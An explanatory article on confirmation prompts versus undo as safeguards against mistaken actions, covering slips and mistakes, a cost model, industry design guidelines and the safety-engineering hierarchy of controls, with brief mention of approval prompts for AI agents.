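# Confirmation prompts and undo as safeguards against mistaken actions

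## Slips, mistakes and the points at which software can catch them

A confirmation prompt is a question, such as "Delete this folder?", that a person must answer before software carries out an action. Undo is a command that restores the state from before an action. Both guard against commands that people come to regret, and much everyday software has both. A word processor, for example, can undo typing but asks about unsaved work when someone closes the file. Interface designers have long argued that undo is the better safeguard. Others defend prompts for rare actions with serious consequences, and safety engineers would rather change the design before relying on either. The same choice now comes up with AI agents, which carry out tasks by issuing their own commands to files, programs or online services.

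Suppose a woman clearing out a shared drive wants to delete the folder "Client drafts", but her pointer lands one row too low and she selects "Client contracts" before pressing Delete. If the software uses a confirmation prompt, a box appears naming the contracts folder, and she has a second or two in which she might notice the wrong name and cancel. If she clicks through, the folder is gone. If the software offers undo instead, the contracts folder disappears from the list at once. She can restore it with a keypress if she notices that it is missing or that the drafts are still there.

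A user might deliberately delete a contracts folder because she wrongly believes a colleague has already copied it to the archive. The confirmation prompt shows the name she expects, so she can read every word and still answer yes. She has no immediate reason to use undo either, because the folder list looks as she intended. She discovers the mistake three weeks later, when somebody asks for a contract, and can recover the folder only if the software still has it.

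### Two kinds of error

Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action other than the one the person intended, and based his categories on roughly 1,000 recorded incidents. He deliberately excluded errors in deciding what to do. Those errors are mistakes, in which the person correctly carries out a plan that is wrong or rests on a wrong belief. The psychologist James Reason makes the same distinction. His definition of slips, as quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, covers failures of execution whether or not the plan was good. He groups lapses, which are failures of memory, with slips. Lapses matter less here because many of them are failures to act, which leave no action for a prompt to interrupt or an undo command to reverse.

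Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes two prescribing errors. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who fails to reduce a dose for a patient with kidney disease, because he doesn't know that such patients need less, has made a mistake. A screen that asked them to confirm the dose would give the physician a chance to notice the wrong number, but the junior doctor would see no error because the dose shown would be the one he intended.

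Confirmation prompts catch only some slips. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) gives two examples. In the first, he means to type a capital W but hits the keyboard command for closing a window. A dialog box appears, and the surprise of seeing it is enough to alert him. In the second, he means to close a window, but the wrong one is active. He expects the dialog box, doesn't read it, and loses his work. Norman classes the second case as both a slip and a mistake.

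The woman who clicked the wrong row is in much the same position as Norman in his second example. She meant to delete something, so she expects a box about deleting something, and only one word in it shows that anything is wrong. Norman observes that people at this point tend to focus on the action rather than the object it will affect. So even among slips, a prompt works well against a command nobody meant to give, but much less well against the right command aimed at the wrong target. It may become less effective still if people stop reading a box they have seen many times.

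Noticing an error after acting depends on much the same thing as noticing it in a confirmation prompt. Norman argued in the 1981 paper that detection needs feedback and a discrepancy between what the person expected and what occurred. A prompt lets the person make that comparison before the action, and undo relies on the person making it afterwards. A slip produces a discrepancy at both points, but a mistake produces none at either because everything that follows agrees with the wrong plan. *The Design of Everyday Things* adds that smooth execution can even make the person more confident. Some outside event has to expose the mistake. Reason, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may dispute them even after they are discovered.

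This suggests a modest case for undo. It is no better than a prompt at revealing a false belief, but it allows more time to discover one. A prompt is over in two seconds, whereas an action can still be undone when somebody asks for the contract, if the software keeps the old state that long.

The mix of errors also varies with users' experience. Norman holds that novices are more likely to make mistakes and experts more likely to make slips, since experts perform familiar steps without attending to them. A prompt that works tolerably in one office may therefore prevent few errors in another.

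### Restoring a state, making good an effect, or neither

Strictly, undoing an action means restoring the earlier state, though people also use the word loosely for anything that repairs an error. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of agents' actions, lists three conditions. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted must already be able to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. These conditions also apply to a person at a keyboard. A woman who deletes a folder of contracts can restore it exactly if it is in a trash folder she can open and nobody has looked for it in the meantime. If only an administrator can open the backup, she can't undo the deletion herself. If a client has meanwhile been told that the firm has no contract on file, restoring the folder won't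 change what the client was told.

When the earlier state cannot be restored, a new action may still compensate for the mistaken one without erasing it. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a paper on how databases handle change, gives the example of a firm that has underpaid a worker and makes a second payment for the missing amount instead of reversing the first. Bookkeepers followed the same rule long before computers, correcting errors by adding new entries and never altering old ones. *Task-State Governance* gives the example of a cancellation message sent after an erroneous notification. The recipient has then received two messages, which is usually tolerable but not the same as having received none.

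Gray called an action "real" if nobody can undo it once it is done. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal, firing a missile and handing over a dollar bill. The other person may give the dollar back if asked, which is a form of compensation, but firing a missile has no similar remedy. *Revisable by Design*, which sorts the actions of AI agents, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, so whether an action is irreversible depends partly on how much someone will pay to repair it.

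The harm a slip does depends on the software too. Pressing Delete by mistake is harmless if deleted files go to the trash, but otherwise the files are lost. A slip can also destroy the means of recovery. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which typing "edit" in the wrong mode erased the whole manuscript and then removed the ability to undo the damage.

### What each safeguard costs

A rough model makes the comparison easier to argue about. Suppose people carry out N actions and a share p of them are errors. A prompt takes t of their time on every action, right or wrong, and its catch rate c is the share of errors that it stops. An error that goes through and stays unrepaired costs L. With undo, people notice a share d of the errors while they can still reverse them (the detection rate), and each reversal costs u. If time and losses are in the same unit, then approximately:

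Cost with a prompt = N·t + N·p·(1 − c)·L

Cost with undo = N·p·[d·u + (1 − d)·L]

The prompt charges everybody a little. Undo charges only those who err.

In a hypothetical example, people make 10,000 deletions, 100 of them by mistake. A confirmation prompt that takes two seconds per deletion adds about five and a half hours in total. If the prompt stops 30% of the mistakes (c = 0.3), 70 still cause losses. If people instead reverse 90% of the mistakes with undo (d = 0.9), only 10 do.

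The 1% figure has limited support. Gray wrote that even under very careful management, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorization error. MIT's interface-design notes, *Lecture 7 Safety*, give a typical error rate of 1–5% for each step of a learned procedure, depending on context. Neither figure measures how often people delete the wrong folder. Gray's covers transactions that failed, not incorrect ones that went through, and the lecture's includes clicks that miss a button, so 1% may well be too high.

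The values of c and d each combine slips and mistakes. The MIT notes mention statistics in which about 60% of errors are slips or lapses, but warn that this figure also varies a great deal. If a prompt stopped half of those and no mistakes, c would be 0.3. For d to reach 0.9 with the same mix, people would have to notice every slip and three-quarters of the mistakes in time to undo them. That is optimistic, and probably only realistic where the software keeps deleted things for weeks.

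The prompt is cheaper when

t < p·[(c − d)·L + d·u]

In the example, c is far below d and u is small, so the right-hand side is negative and even a prompt that took no time would be the worse option. We can see what reverses this result by assuming that a loss wastes one hour and a reversal takes ten seconds, then changing one or two values at a time.

| Change from the example | Cost with a prompt | Cost with undo | Cheaper |
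|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 hours | 10.3 hours | Undo |
| People notice only 20% of errors in time | 75.6 hours | 80.1 hours | Prompt, narrowly |
| A reversal takes 50 minutes of work | 75.6 hours | 85.0 hours | Prompt |
| The prompt stops 95% of errors and a loss costs eight hours | 45.6 hours | 80.3 hours | Prompt |
| The action is irreversible (d = 0) | 75.6 hours | 100 hours | Prompt |
| Irreversible, and a loss costs five minutes | 11.4 hours | 8.3 hours | No safeguard |
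| Irreversible, and one action in 10,000 is wrong | 6.3 hours | 1 hour | No safeguard |

An irreversible action has a detection rate of zero by definition, because even if the woman sees her error at once, she can't reverse it. In those rows, "undo" means having no safeguard. Even a poor prompt can then be worth having if the loss L is greater than t/(p·c), which is about 11 minutes with the example's figures. If errors are a hundred times rarer, the threshold rises to about 18 hours, so the familiar advice to confirm rare and irreversible actions holds only when the losses are also large.

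The row with the 50-minute reversal is roughly an example of compensation. Reversing the errors was possible, but it took so much effort that preventing a minority of them would have been less work.

Neither safeguard handles mistakes well. If every error were a mistake and the action irreversible, c and d would both be near zero, and the prompt would take up five and a half hours and prevent almost nothing. Asking again won't help someone who has a false belief, but telling her something she doesn't know might, for instance that the archive holds no copy of this folder.

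Software can use both safeguards at once. In the example, adding a prompt to undo would stop 30 errors that would otherwise have wasted about six minutes each on average, since people would have reversed most of them. The prompt would save about three hours but take up five and a half. It would break even if each loss wasted a little under two hours. Even that estimate overstates the prompt's benefit, because the slips it stops are largely ones people would have noticed anyway.

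The model leaves out the cost of building undo and storing old states, treats every loss as equally bad, and measures a prompt's burden only in seconds, though an interruption can also make people lose their place. Accounting for these factors could make the prompt the better choice in the closer rows, but would not in the first row, where the gap is about sevenfold.

When software agents propose actions, the confirmation prompt becomes an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow what the agent has proposed. A person who presses Delete can compare the dialog box with what she meant to do. If an agent proposes the deletion, she has no such intention to compare it with and must work out whether the action serves the task, so a catch rate measured on ordinary dialog boxes can't simply be used as the value of c.

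## The case for undo instead of "Are you sure?"

Advocates of undo believe that routine confirmation prompts catch almost no mistakes, because people stop thinking about a question they nearly always answer the same way. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Humane Interface* (2000). He concluded that software should let people undo their actions instead of asking them to confirm.

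### How a prompt becomes part of the gesture

In an email listing his design rules, Raskin (2002) defined a gesture as an action that a person finishes without conscious thought once she has started it. A beginning typist types the letter "t" as one gesture, while a more experienced typist types the whole word "the" as one. Someone who deletes files every day can likewise come to press Delete and then Enter, to answer the prompt, as a single gesture. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (2007), a List Apart article for web designers, Raskin's son Aza wrote that people learn to close a window and click "Okay" in the same way, as one continuous gesture.

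Neither Raskin treats this habit as a failing. Jef wanted people to be able to operate a whole interface by habit, so that they could keep their attention on their work. But a prompt protects people only if they stop and think, and they had no reason to at the previous few hundred prompts. So when someone selects the wrong folder, she confirms the deletion before she notices the mistake.

In Salon's *Undo me!* (2000), Simson Garfinkel set out Jef Raskin's argument and described how he lost a document himself. He was taking minutes at a board meeting on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organizer, when a board member asked him to beam her a copy. He chose what he thought was "Beam Memo" from a menu, saw what looked like a prompt to confirm beaming the memo, and clicked "OK". He had chosen "Delete Memo", so clicking "OK" deleted the minutes.

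Garfinkel looked at the box but read into it the words he expected, so this isn't purely a case of habit. His mistake also weakens the more hopeful of Norman's two examples, in which the surprise of a dialog box alerted Norman. Typing a capital letter doesn't normally produce a box, but Garfinkel evidently found nothing odd about one asking him to confirm the beaming. If so, every prompt on a harmless command makes the prompts on dangerous ones a little less surprising.

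David Platt makes a similar complaint about overuse in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005). He compares confirmation boxes to the shepherd boy who cried wolf, and says he has never seen anyone click "No" in relief. This is weak evidence, because Norman's surprise saved him in that way, and people easily forget deletions they cancelled. Platt wants to abolish confirmation everywhere, but one can argue for undo from the milder claim that routine prompts stop too few errors to justify the time they take.

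People can tap a confirmation button by accident, or miss the question altogether. Thunderguy's blog post *Undo is better than Confirm* (2009) points out that a person who has just clicked a button by accident still has a finger on it, so they may accidentally click the new button too. The designer Steven Hoober describes running into this problem with lists on phones in UXmatters' *Are You Sure?* (2020). He first replaced the usual message box with a question inside the row, so that people could see which item they were about to remove. Then he moved buttons away from the first tap where there was room, and blocked further taps on the row for a fraction of a second. Some people still deleted things by accident. Others tapped "Remove" and went on to something else without noticing the question. Hoober's summary of the column, *"Are You Sure?" vs. Undo* (2020), says that everyone preferred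 this design but performed badly with it. He gives no figures, but he was criticizing his own design after trying hard to make it work.

Both Raskins reject the idea of making the prompt impossible to answer by habit. Jef Raskin's theory is that people have only one "locus of attention", the thing they are actively thinking about. In his published corrections to *The Humane Interface*, he says that even an unpredictable confirming action can't stop people from confirming without reconsidering the decision. He adds that the new task occupies their attention, so they may forget to ask whether the original command was right.

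Aza Raskin gives the example of the online game Guild Wars, in which players must type a character's name to delete it. He thinks they will concentrate on the typing rather than on whether to delete the character. He also objects that effortful confirmation is annoying and slow, but concedes that neither problem matters much here because players rarely delete characters. So for rare actions, his case depends only on the claim about attention, which he doesn't support with measurements.

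### What people gain from undo

Undo lets people keep the fast gesture. Platt argues that repairing relatively few errors takes less effort than interrupting everybody to prevent them, which is the reasoning behind the model above. He and others also claim a benefit that the model leaves out.

*The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, which Ben Shneiderman first drew up in 1985, includes the rule that actions should be easy to reverse. He argues that reversibility relieves anxiety and encourages people to explore unfamiliar options. Michael Good writes in *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design* that people who fear an error they can't recover from become timid with the computer. Etude, a text editor whose design began in 1979, had an undo key partly for this reason. Platt observes that menus and toolbar pictures often don't make clear what a command will do. If people can undo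 a command, they can find out by trying it, and he regards such trial and error as the main way humans learn.

A prompt can't give them this freedom. "Are you sure you want to flatten the layers?" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what flattening does. Platt thinks the prompt will only add to the user's confusion and spare the programmer the work of explaining the command properly. So undo would have some advantage for learners even if prompts caught far more errors than undo's advocates believe.

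Alan Cooper objects to confirmation prompts as bad manners. In a passage from *About Face*, reproduced in Signal v. Noise's *Are you Sure?*, he writes that software should delete a file when told to, without second-guessing the person, and be ready to undelete it because there is always a chance she is wrong. One of his examples fits this argument poorly, because printing can't be undone. Someone sends a document to the printer, goes for coffee and comes back to a prompt to confirm that he wants to print. The prompt is a nuisance because an unwanted page costs almost nothing, so the right design here has no safeguard.

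### From Lisp to the trash can

Undo is older than the personal computer. In *History of Interlisp*, Warren Teitelman recalls introducing it in 1970 in BBN-LISP, a programming system built at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. FRESS, a text system that Brown University began developing in 1968, may instead have been the first system with undo.

Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, gives an example much like the wrong-folder slip. A programmer tells the computer to remove a property from every item on a list called ELTS, then realizes he meant ELEMENTS. He types UNDO, then a second short command that repeats the operation on the right list. The system could do this because it kept a history of commands and the information needed to reverse them. If the programmer noticed his error only after making several useful changes, he could reverse only the faulty command and keep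 those changes.

Teitelman expected people to object that undo would promote sloppy working habits. He replied that critics had said the same of interactive computing in general, and that programmers who no longer had to foresee every consequence could pay more attention to the problem they were solving. His system also used confirmation prompts. It corrected misspelled words in commands and told the user, but it asked for approval before correcting a user's program, and went ahead if nobody answered within a set time. The user could undo either kind of correction.

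Undo reached office software as a replacement for a step much like a confirmation prompt. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* (2012), Larry Tesler describes NLS, an editor his colleagues at the Xerox PARC research center used in the early 1970s. To delete a word, a person typed the command, pointed at the word and then had to give a separate "accept" signal. Tesler and Jeff Rulifson proposed selecting the text first and having each command take effect at once. People could correct a wrong selection by selecting again and a wrong command by undoing it. They modeled undo on Teitelman's command. Tesler and another colleague, Tim Mott, then built an editor called Gypsy, finished in 1975, which had a dedicated undo key. In a 1981 comparison, experienced Gypsy users completed a set of editing tasks in two-thirds of the time experienced NLS users took. The missing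 accept step can explain only part of that difference, because the two editors differed in many other ways.

Tesler later moved to Apple, which made Undo the first command in the Edit menu of standard Macintosh applications. The trash can protected deleted files in a similar way, since they stay there until someone empties it. Platt argues that if undo were done properly, emptying the trash would be the only destructive operation left. Even for that, he would prefer a special action used for nothing else, or automatic deletion after a set period, to a confirmation box.

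### Visible, deep and dependable

In *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (March 2005), Guido van Rossum praised a small feature of Gmail. When someone writing a reply clicked the Discard button, which was right next to Save, Gmail closed the editor and displayed a notice that it had discarded the message, with an "Undo discard" link that restored the reply. The table compares this with a dialog that reads "Discard this reply?"

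| What happened | With a dialog | With the "Undo discard" link |
|---|---|---|
| She meant to discard the reply | She has to click again | She carries on |
| She clicked Discard instead of Save, and would notice the editor vanish | She keeps the reply only if she reads the dialog before answering | She clicks the link and gets the reply back |
| She made the same slip and notices nothing | She probably answers by habit and loses the reply | She loses the reply when the link goes |
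| She meant to discard it but soon has second thoughts | She has lost the reply | She gets it back if the link is still there |

Most of the benefit is in the second row. A dialog requires her to spot one wrong word, whereas the link appears where her half-written reply was a moment ago. In his article, Aza Raskin praises a similar link for deleted mail because it saves people from hunting for an undo command. Gmail also moved deleted mail to the trash, so anyone who missed the link could still recover the message there.

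Other deletions are less obvious. A folder that disappears from a list of 200 may leave no visible gap. Microsoft warns in its guidance that undo isn't sufficient if people don't realize they have made an error, and tells designers to make undesirable outcomes obvious. Hoober therefore leaves a deleted row in place, dimmed and in a different color, with an Undo button on it.

Undo can also help people who know that something is wrong but not what. Aza Raskin deleted the wrong events from Google Calendar, which asked for confirmation but had no undo, and he couldn't tell which events he had lost. Garfinkel describes a man who spent hours searching his accounts in the finance program Quicken before finding that he had changed the year of a card charge from 1999 to 1909. A command that reversed his last change would have repaired the entry without a search, provided he used it before making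 many other changes.

Undo should also reach back over several steps. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) describes early versions of Microsoft Word that treated each typed character as a separate action and could reverse only the last one. Someone who accidentally typed over a selected passage had usually typed several more characters before noticing, and by then could not recover the passage. Word 6 could undo up to 100 steps, but this meant a person could scroll too far down the list and undo everything back to a blank page. She could redo it all, but if she accidentally pressed the space bar first, Word treated the space as a new edit and discarded the commands waiting to be redone. Dix and colleagues suggested a confirmation prompt for large undos.

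People also need to know that undo will work. On Garfinkel's Palm Pilot, undo could reverse changes to a memo's text but couldn't restore a deleted memo. In Word 5.1, switching to the outline view disabled undo. Dix and colleagues argue that undo that works 99% of the time may encourage people to take more risks, and so cause some losses that more care would have prevented.

That is plausible, but people would have to take far more risks for undo to be harmful overall. If undo fails for one error in 100, people would have to make 100 times as many errors to lose as much as they would without it. This assumes that undo fails no more often for serious errors than for trivial ones, which wasn't true of the Palm Pilot. According to a review on Slashdot, Jef Raskin's remedy was a universal undo and redo built into the system, which people would invoke with the same gesture whatever they were doing.

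### What the advocates concede

None of them claims that undo is easy to build. Platt says it takes an enormous amount of effort, and Garfinkel explains that a program must remember every change to the user's data. Aza Raskin admits that a warning is easier for programmers but doesn't accept this as an excuse. Tesler says that somebody has to deal with the complexity, and that it should be the developer rather than the user.

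Hoober, who has worked as a database developer, proposes a simpler form of undo that delays the deletion. The software marks the row and deletes it only when the person finishes and leaves the page, so the Undo button just has to remove the mark. If the connection fails first, the mark disappears and the data is kept. This helps someone who notices a slip while still looking at the list, but not someone who learns three weeks later that she needed the contracts she deleted.

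Undo is harder with shared data, as readers of Aza Raskin's article pointed out. One used a collaborative text editor and sometimes deleted other people's writing by accident. The article doesn't say whether everyone should be able to reverse such a deletion or only the person who made it, or what should happen if somebody has since typed in the same place. Another reader raised privacy, since people may delete a file so that no copy remains. A third replied that the software could tell users how long the deletion would stay reversible. That would make the delay clear, but some may not want any delay.

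Jef Raskin accepts that people can miss a brief notice. Someone who is typing may never see a message that disappears at the next keystroke. He recommends letting such messages fade gradually and keeping a permanent log of them. The log would help people find out what happened, but they could act on it only if the software still had the old state.

The advocates disagree most about actions that affect other people or can't be reversed. Aza Raskin's slogan begins with "never", but he ends by applying it to users deleting their own work, which leaves out sending messages or making payments. Shneiderman asks for reversibility only "as much as possible", and accepts required confirmation of a delete command as one of a few exceptions to consistent design. Thunderguy concedes in a reply to a reader that confirmation might be the best option for sending email or formatting a disk. Software can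 hold an email before sending it, but one of Aza Raskin's readers objected that any delay would annoy people with urgent messages.

Platt makes no such exception. His claim that only emptying the trash need be destructive is reasonable for files on one person's computer, but a sent email or a payment can't be recovered from the trash. He also argues that a supermarket clerk doesn't ask shoppers to confirm their purchases because they can return what they don't want. But returns depend on the shop's agreement, so they are a form of compensation rather than undo.

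Platt concedes that an attentive clerk would say something to a customer buying a flashlight and the wrong size of batteries. He would rather sell the flashlight with batteries already in it. Where that isn't possible, the clerk's question is still worth asking, because she asks only when she notices a problem the customer has missed.

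## The case for confirming rare and costly actions

Defenders of confirmation prompts support them for actions that people seldom take and can't reverse, such as wiping a disk, but accept most of the criticism of routine prompts. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide for Windows 7, uses the caption "The original annoying confirmation" for a bare "Are you sure?" box.

Cancelling a command before it runs does no harm, but even a good undo command can leave damage behind. If an administrator restarts the wrong server, the machine may be running again in a few minutes with all its files, but everyone who was using it has lost their connection and perhaps some work. A prompt that made her stop would have prevented the interruption. The case for asking first therefore covers some actions that look reversible because the system's state can be restored, even though users can't recover the time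 they lost.

A prompt can also tell people something they didn't know. Microsoft advises designers never to state the obvious in a confirmation, and to give a good reason not to continue. GitHub is a site where programmers store their projects in "repositories". According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, deleting a private repository also deletes all its forks, which are copies of it, often made by other people. An owner who didn't know this would be making a mistake rather than a slip, and a warning could correct her belief in time. With undo alone, she might not find out until a colleague complained.

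The habit of confirming automatically, which the Raskins describe, takes practice to form, and someone who deletes a repository once a year gets very little. Rare prompts may therefore still surprise people, as the one that saved Norman's window did. But designers control only their own program, and someone who sees its prompt once a year may already have dismissed 20 other boxes that day. Apple tells developers to avoid alerts unless "absolutely necessary", yet The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of alerts* (2025) describes macOS as notorious for showing too many, particularly about privacy.

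### When to ask

Apple's *Alerts*, part of its guidelines for app designers, calls for an alert before an uncommon destructive action that people can't undo, in case they started it by accident. It advises against an alert for common actions that people can undo, even destructive ones such as deleting an email.

That leaves out actions that are both common and irreversible. Microsoft's *Commanding basics* recommends a prompt before some of these, including making a purchase (unless the user has opted out), submitting a form, overwriting a file, permanently deleting data and closing a file without saving. Microsoft considers a simple undo command usually enough for ordinary file deletion, renaming and text editing. With more work, developers could make some of the actions that need a prompt reversible too. For example, MIT's notes point out that automatic saving could do this for closing an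 unsaved file.

Primer's *ConfirmationDialog*, from GitHub's design system, recommends a prompt before sending notifications or completing transactions, but not before anything people do regularly. These rules conflict for someone who sends notifications all day. One solution is to prompt only in unusual cases. A bank could process ordinary payments without a prompt but ask a customer who usually pays about $450 to confirm a $4,500 payment. Such prompts stay rare and appear when an error is more likely than usual, which raises p in the model.

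Microsoft's older guide also advises removing a prompt if people are likely to give the same answer about 98% of the time. Applied strictly, this test would remove some useful prompts. People intended 99% of the deletions in the earlier example, yet the prompt was still worth having when a deletion was irreversible and had serious consequences. Microsoft allows exceptions for security, legal and safety issues, and accepts a prompt before formatting a drive, where presumably nearly everyone says yes. The test suits minor errors, but for serious ones designers also need to consider how much people could lose in the other 2% of cases.

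Some companies match the effort of confirming to the possible harm. Cloudscape's *Delete patterns* (2020), from the design system of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes three levels:

- One click deletes something that isn't running and is easy to recreate.
- A simple prompt comes before deleting something that would take longer to recreate but whose loss won't affect other systems.
- The person must type a confirmation if the deletion might break other systems or cause an outage.

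A cloud service may need hours to rebuild something, even if the form to recreate it takes a minute to fill in. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025) extends the grading to changes proposed by generative AI. *Destructive actions*, from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, instead sorts actions by whether people can undo them. The software acts at once if they can, and asks for confirmation only if they can't.

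### Wording, buttons and defaults

A useful prompt names the object and the consequence. Primer advises against using "This action cannot be undone" on its own, and prefers a sentence that names the repository and says its files and history will also be deleted. If someone means to delete a folder of old drafts but clicks one row too low, the prompt should at least show the name of the selected folder. Adding "412 files, last changed today" might help more, because she wouldn't expect old drafts to have changed today.

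When someone copied a file over another with the same name, Windows XP showed a prompt with plenty of detail, but little of it was useful. It gave rounded file sizes and the icon of the program that opened the files, and Microsoft admits that people couldn't tell from these whether the two files were the same. Windows Vista's prompt gave more information and let people keep both files, so those who weren't sure no longer had to choose between them.

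Designers mostly agree that "OK" is a poor label for a button. Apple's 2017 talk *Writing Great Alerts* shows a box headed "Cancel download?" with the buttons "Cancel" and "OK". Someone who wants to stop the download could reasonably press either. Apple recommends verbs such as "Erase" or "Delete" instead.

Microsoft worries that buttons labeled with verbs make confirmation prompts too easy to answer. A person who has just chosen Uninstall may click a button marked "Uninstall" without reading the question. Microsoft's guide suggests using "Uninstall anyway", which hints at a reason to stop, or "Yes" and "No", which require the person to read the question before choosing. Primer, however, rejects "Yes" and "No" as labels.

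Which is better probably depends on the error. Garfinkel thought he was beaming his minutes and clicked "OK". A button marked "Delete" would have contradicted that belief right where he was about to tap. It wouldn't help the woman with the wrong folder, because she expects to see "Delete". "Uninstall anyway" seems the best compromise, provided the box gives a reason to hesitate.

Pressing Return activates the default button. For risky actions, Microsoft makes the safe choice the default, so that a stray keypress does no harm. An earlier version of Apple's *Alerts* page also suggested considering Cancel as the default before a destructive action. Apple revised its advice on default buttons in February 2024, and now tells designers not to make Cancel the default, and to have no default button if they want people to read the alert.

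A safe default works well against a key pressed twice by accident, but it works against habit only until people learn the new sequence. Someone who presses Return out of habit may also wonder why the file is still there. Apple makes an exception to its caution when someone has deliberately chosen Empty Trash, because it values the convenience of confirming with Return over another reminder that the action is destructive. This allows the two-key gesture Jef Raskin warned about, even though people can't undo emptying the trash.

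A prompt should appear only if the user might answer no. Microsoft tells designers not to ask about saving a document when nothing has changed, or when the program itself made the only changes. It also tells them to remove an unnecessary prompt rather than try to justify it by adding a "Don't show this message again" box.

### Harder prompts and the errors they target

When a click seems too easy, designers can require more effort. Designers who want people to stop and think should find ways to make them do so, according to MIT's notes, which cite GitHub. The common ways of doing this guard against different errors.

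| What the person must do | Error it targets | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Type the object's name | Choosing the wrong object | A name copied from the screen, or a bad decision about the right object |
| Type the name of the machine | Giving a command to the wrong computer | A bad decision about the right computer |
| Type a fixed word, such as "confirm" | A stray or reflex click | The wrong object |
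| Add a "force" option to a typed command | Not realizing that the command is destructive | An option added by habit or saved in a script |
| Hold a button down or slide it | An accidental touch | Anything done on purpose |
| Wait until the button becomes active | A double click or a hasty answer | Waiting without reading |
| Get a second person's approval | A false belief or a bad plan | A colleague who shares the belief or doesn't look closely |

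To delete a repository on GitHub, an owner opens its settings, scrolls down to the "Danger Zone" and clicks to delete it. She clicks again to confirm that she wants to, and a third time to confirm that she has read the effects. She then types the repository's name, which GitHub says is to verify that she is deleting the correct one, and clicks a final button. GitHub can restore some repositories for 90 days after deletion, so the typed name isn't always the last safeguard.

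System administrators use a similar check called molly-guard, a small program for Debian, a version of Linux. They often control distant servers over a connection called SSH, in text windows that look much alike, and can easily type a reboot command in the wrong one. According to Debian's *molly-guard* (2008), the program intercepts the command and, if it came over SSH, prompts for the machine's name. An administrator who thinks she is working on "test-1" types that name, and if the window is actually connected to "mail-1", the program blocks the reboot.

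This is a better test than an ordinary prompt, where she has to notice for herself if the displayed name is not the one she intended. Here she enters the name she has in mind, and the software compares it with the machine's actual name. But she has to enter it from memory, because a name she reads off the screen will match whichever machine she is on.

GitHub's version is weaker in this respect because it shows the owner what to type. If she could paste the name, she could copy it from the prompt without checking it. Linux Handbook, a tutorial site, reports that GitHub blocks pasting and argues that typing gives people time to think. The owner can still copy the name letter by letter, but she is more likely to notice a wrong name while typing it than while clicking a button.

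Even typing an object's name from memory shows only that the person has chosen the right object, and deleting it may still be a mistake. The woman who wrongly believes that a colleague has archived the contracts would type "Client contracts" without hesitation.

Companies disagree about what people should type to confirm a deletion. Twilio, which sells communications software, asks for the object's name when the deletion would destroy a lot of unrecoverable data or have a large effect on other things. Cloudscape's *Delete with additional confirmation* (2020) uses the word "confirm" by default, which is the same for every object and so can't reveal that someone has selected the wrong one. The page's example, a server called CMRVMLFVHDVHU0, suggests a practical reason for this default, since nobody remembers a name like that and people would just copy it.

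Scripts run a series of commands automatically, so a confirmation prompt may go unanswered. In PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line language, developers can add a second, stricter prompt to a command. Microsoft's *Requesting confirmation from cmdlets* requires them to also provide a Force option, which skips that prompt, because the command would otherwise fail when nobody was there to answer. Newman (2006), writing for the PowerShell team, shows how to turn off ordinary confirmation for one command or for all of them. Anyone who uses such an option in a script confirms the action once, when writing the script, and every later run proceeds without a prompt.

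GitHub's command-line tool partly guards against deleting the wrong repository. If a delete command doesn't name a repository, the tool deletes the one the user is working in, which may not be the one she intended. GitHub's *gh-repo-delete* therefore ignores the option to skip confirmation unless the command names the repository. This protects someone working in the wrong folder, but not someone running a script that takes names from a faulty list, because the script names each repository.

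Requiring physical effort guards against accidental input, but it doesn't test what the person believes. The forum post *How to design destructive actions (e.g. delete, turn off)* gives the example of the iPhone, which people slide to switch off. That movement is unlikely to happen by chance in a pocket. Holding a button for two seconds works the same way, and a short forced wait stops the accidental second tap that Hoober struggled with. A longer wait gives people time to read, but they may look at the button instead.

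Catching a mistake requires information from a source other than the person making it. Norman has suggested requiring a different person to confirm the most dangerous actions. In the case of the contracts, the ideal person would be the colleague who was supposed to have archived them. Another manager, with no reason to doubt that they had been archived, might approve the deletion as readily as she did.

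Another way to expose a false belief is to require a step before the deletion. Cloudscape's guidance lets designers keep the typing box disabled until the person has, for example, switched off what she wants to delete. If she wrongly thinks nobody uses a server, someone may well complain once it is off, and she can switch it back on. The same page recommends prompting people to save a snapshot, a copy they can use to restore what they delete.

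## The safety engineering case for changing the design before adding a warning

Safety engineers rank protections in a hierarchy of controls, which puts removing a hazard at the top and warnings near the bottom. A confirmation prompt is a kind of warning, so on this view designers should change the software first and use a prompt only for the danger that remains. For example, requiring people to switch off a server before they can delete it gives them some protection even if they never read a prompt.

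### Versions of the hierarchy

Several fields have their own version of the rule that design changes come before warnings. NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, publishes the *Hierarchy of Controls*. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, covers military equipment and its software. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), also known as ISO 12100, is an international standard for machine designers. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness*, written by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, covers medication errors.

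| Version | Order of preference | Where warnings come |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH | Eliminate the hazard; substitute something safer; use engineering controls such as barriers; use administrative controls such as training; give workers protective equipment | No level of their own, but closest to administrative controls |
| Department of Defense | Choose a design without the hazard; alter the design to make accidents rarer or less severe; add features that interrupt an accident; add warning devices; use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Alarms fourth of five, signs fifth |
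| ISO | Make the design inherently safe; add guards and protective devices; give users information | Last of three |
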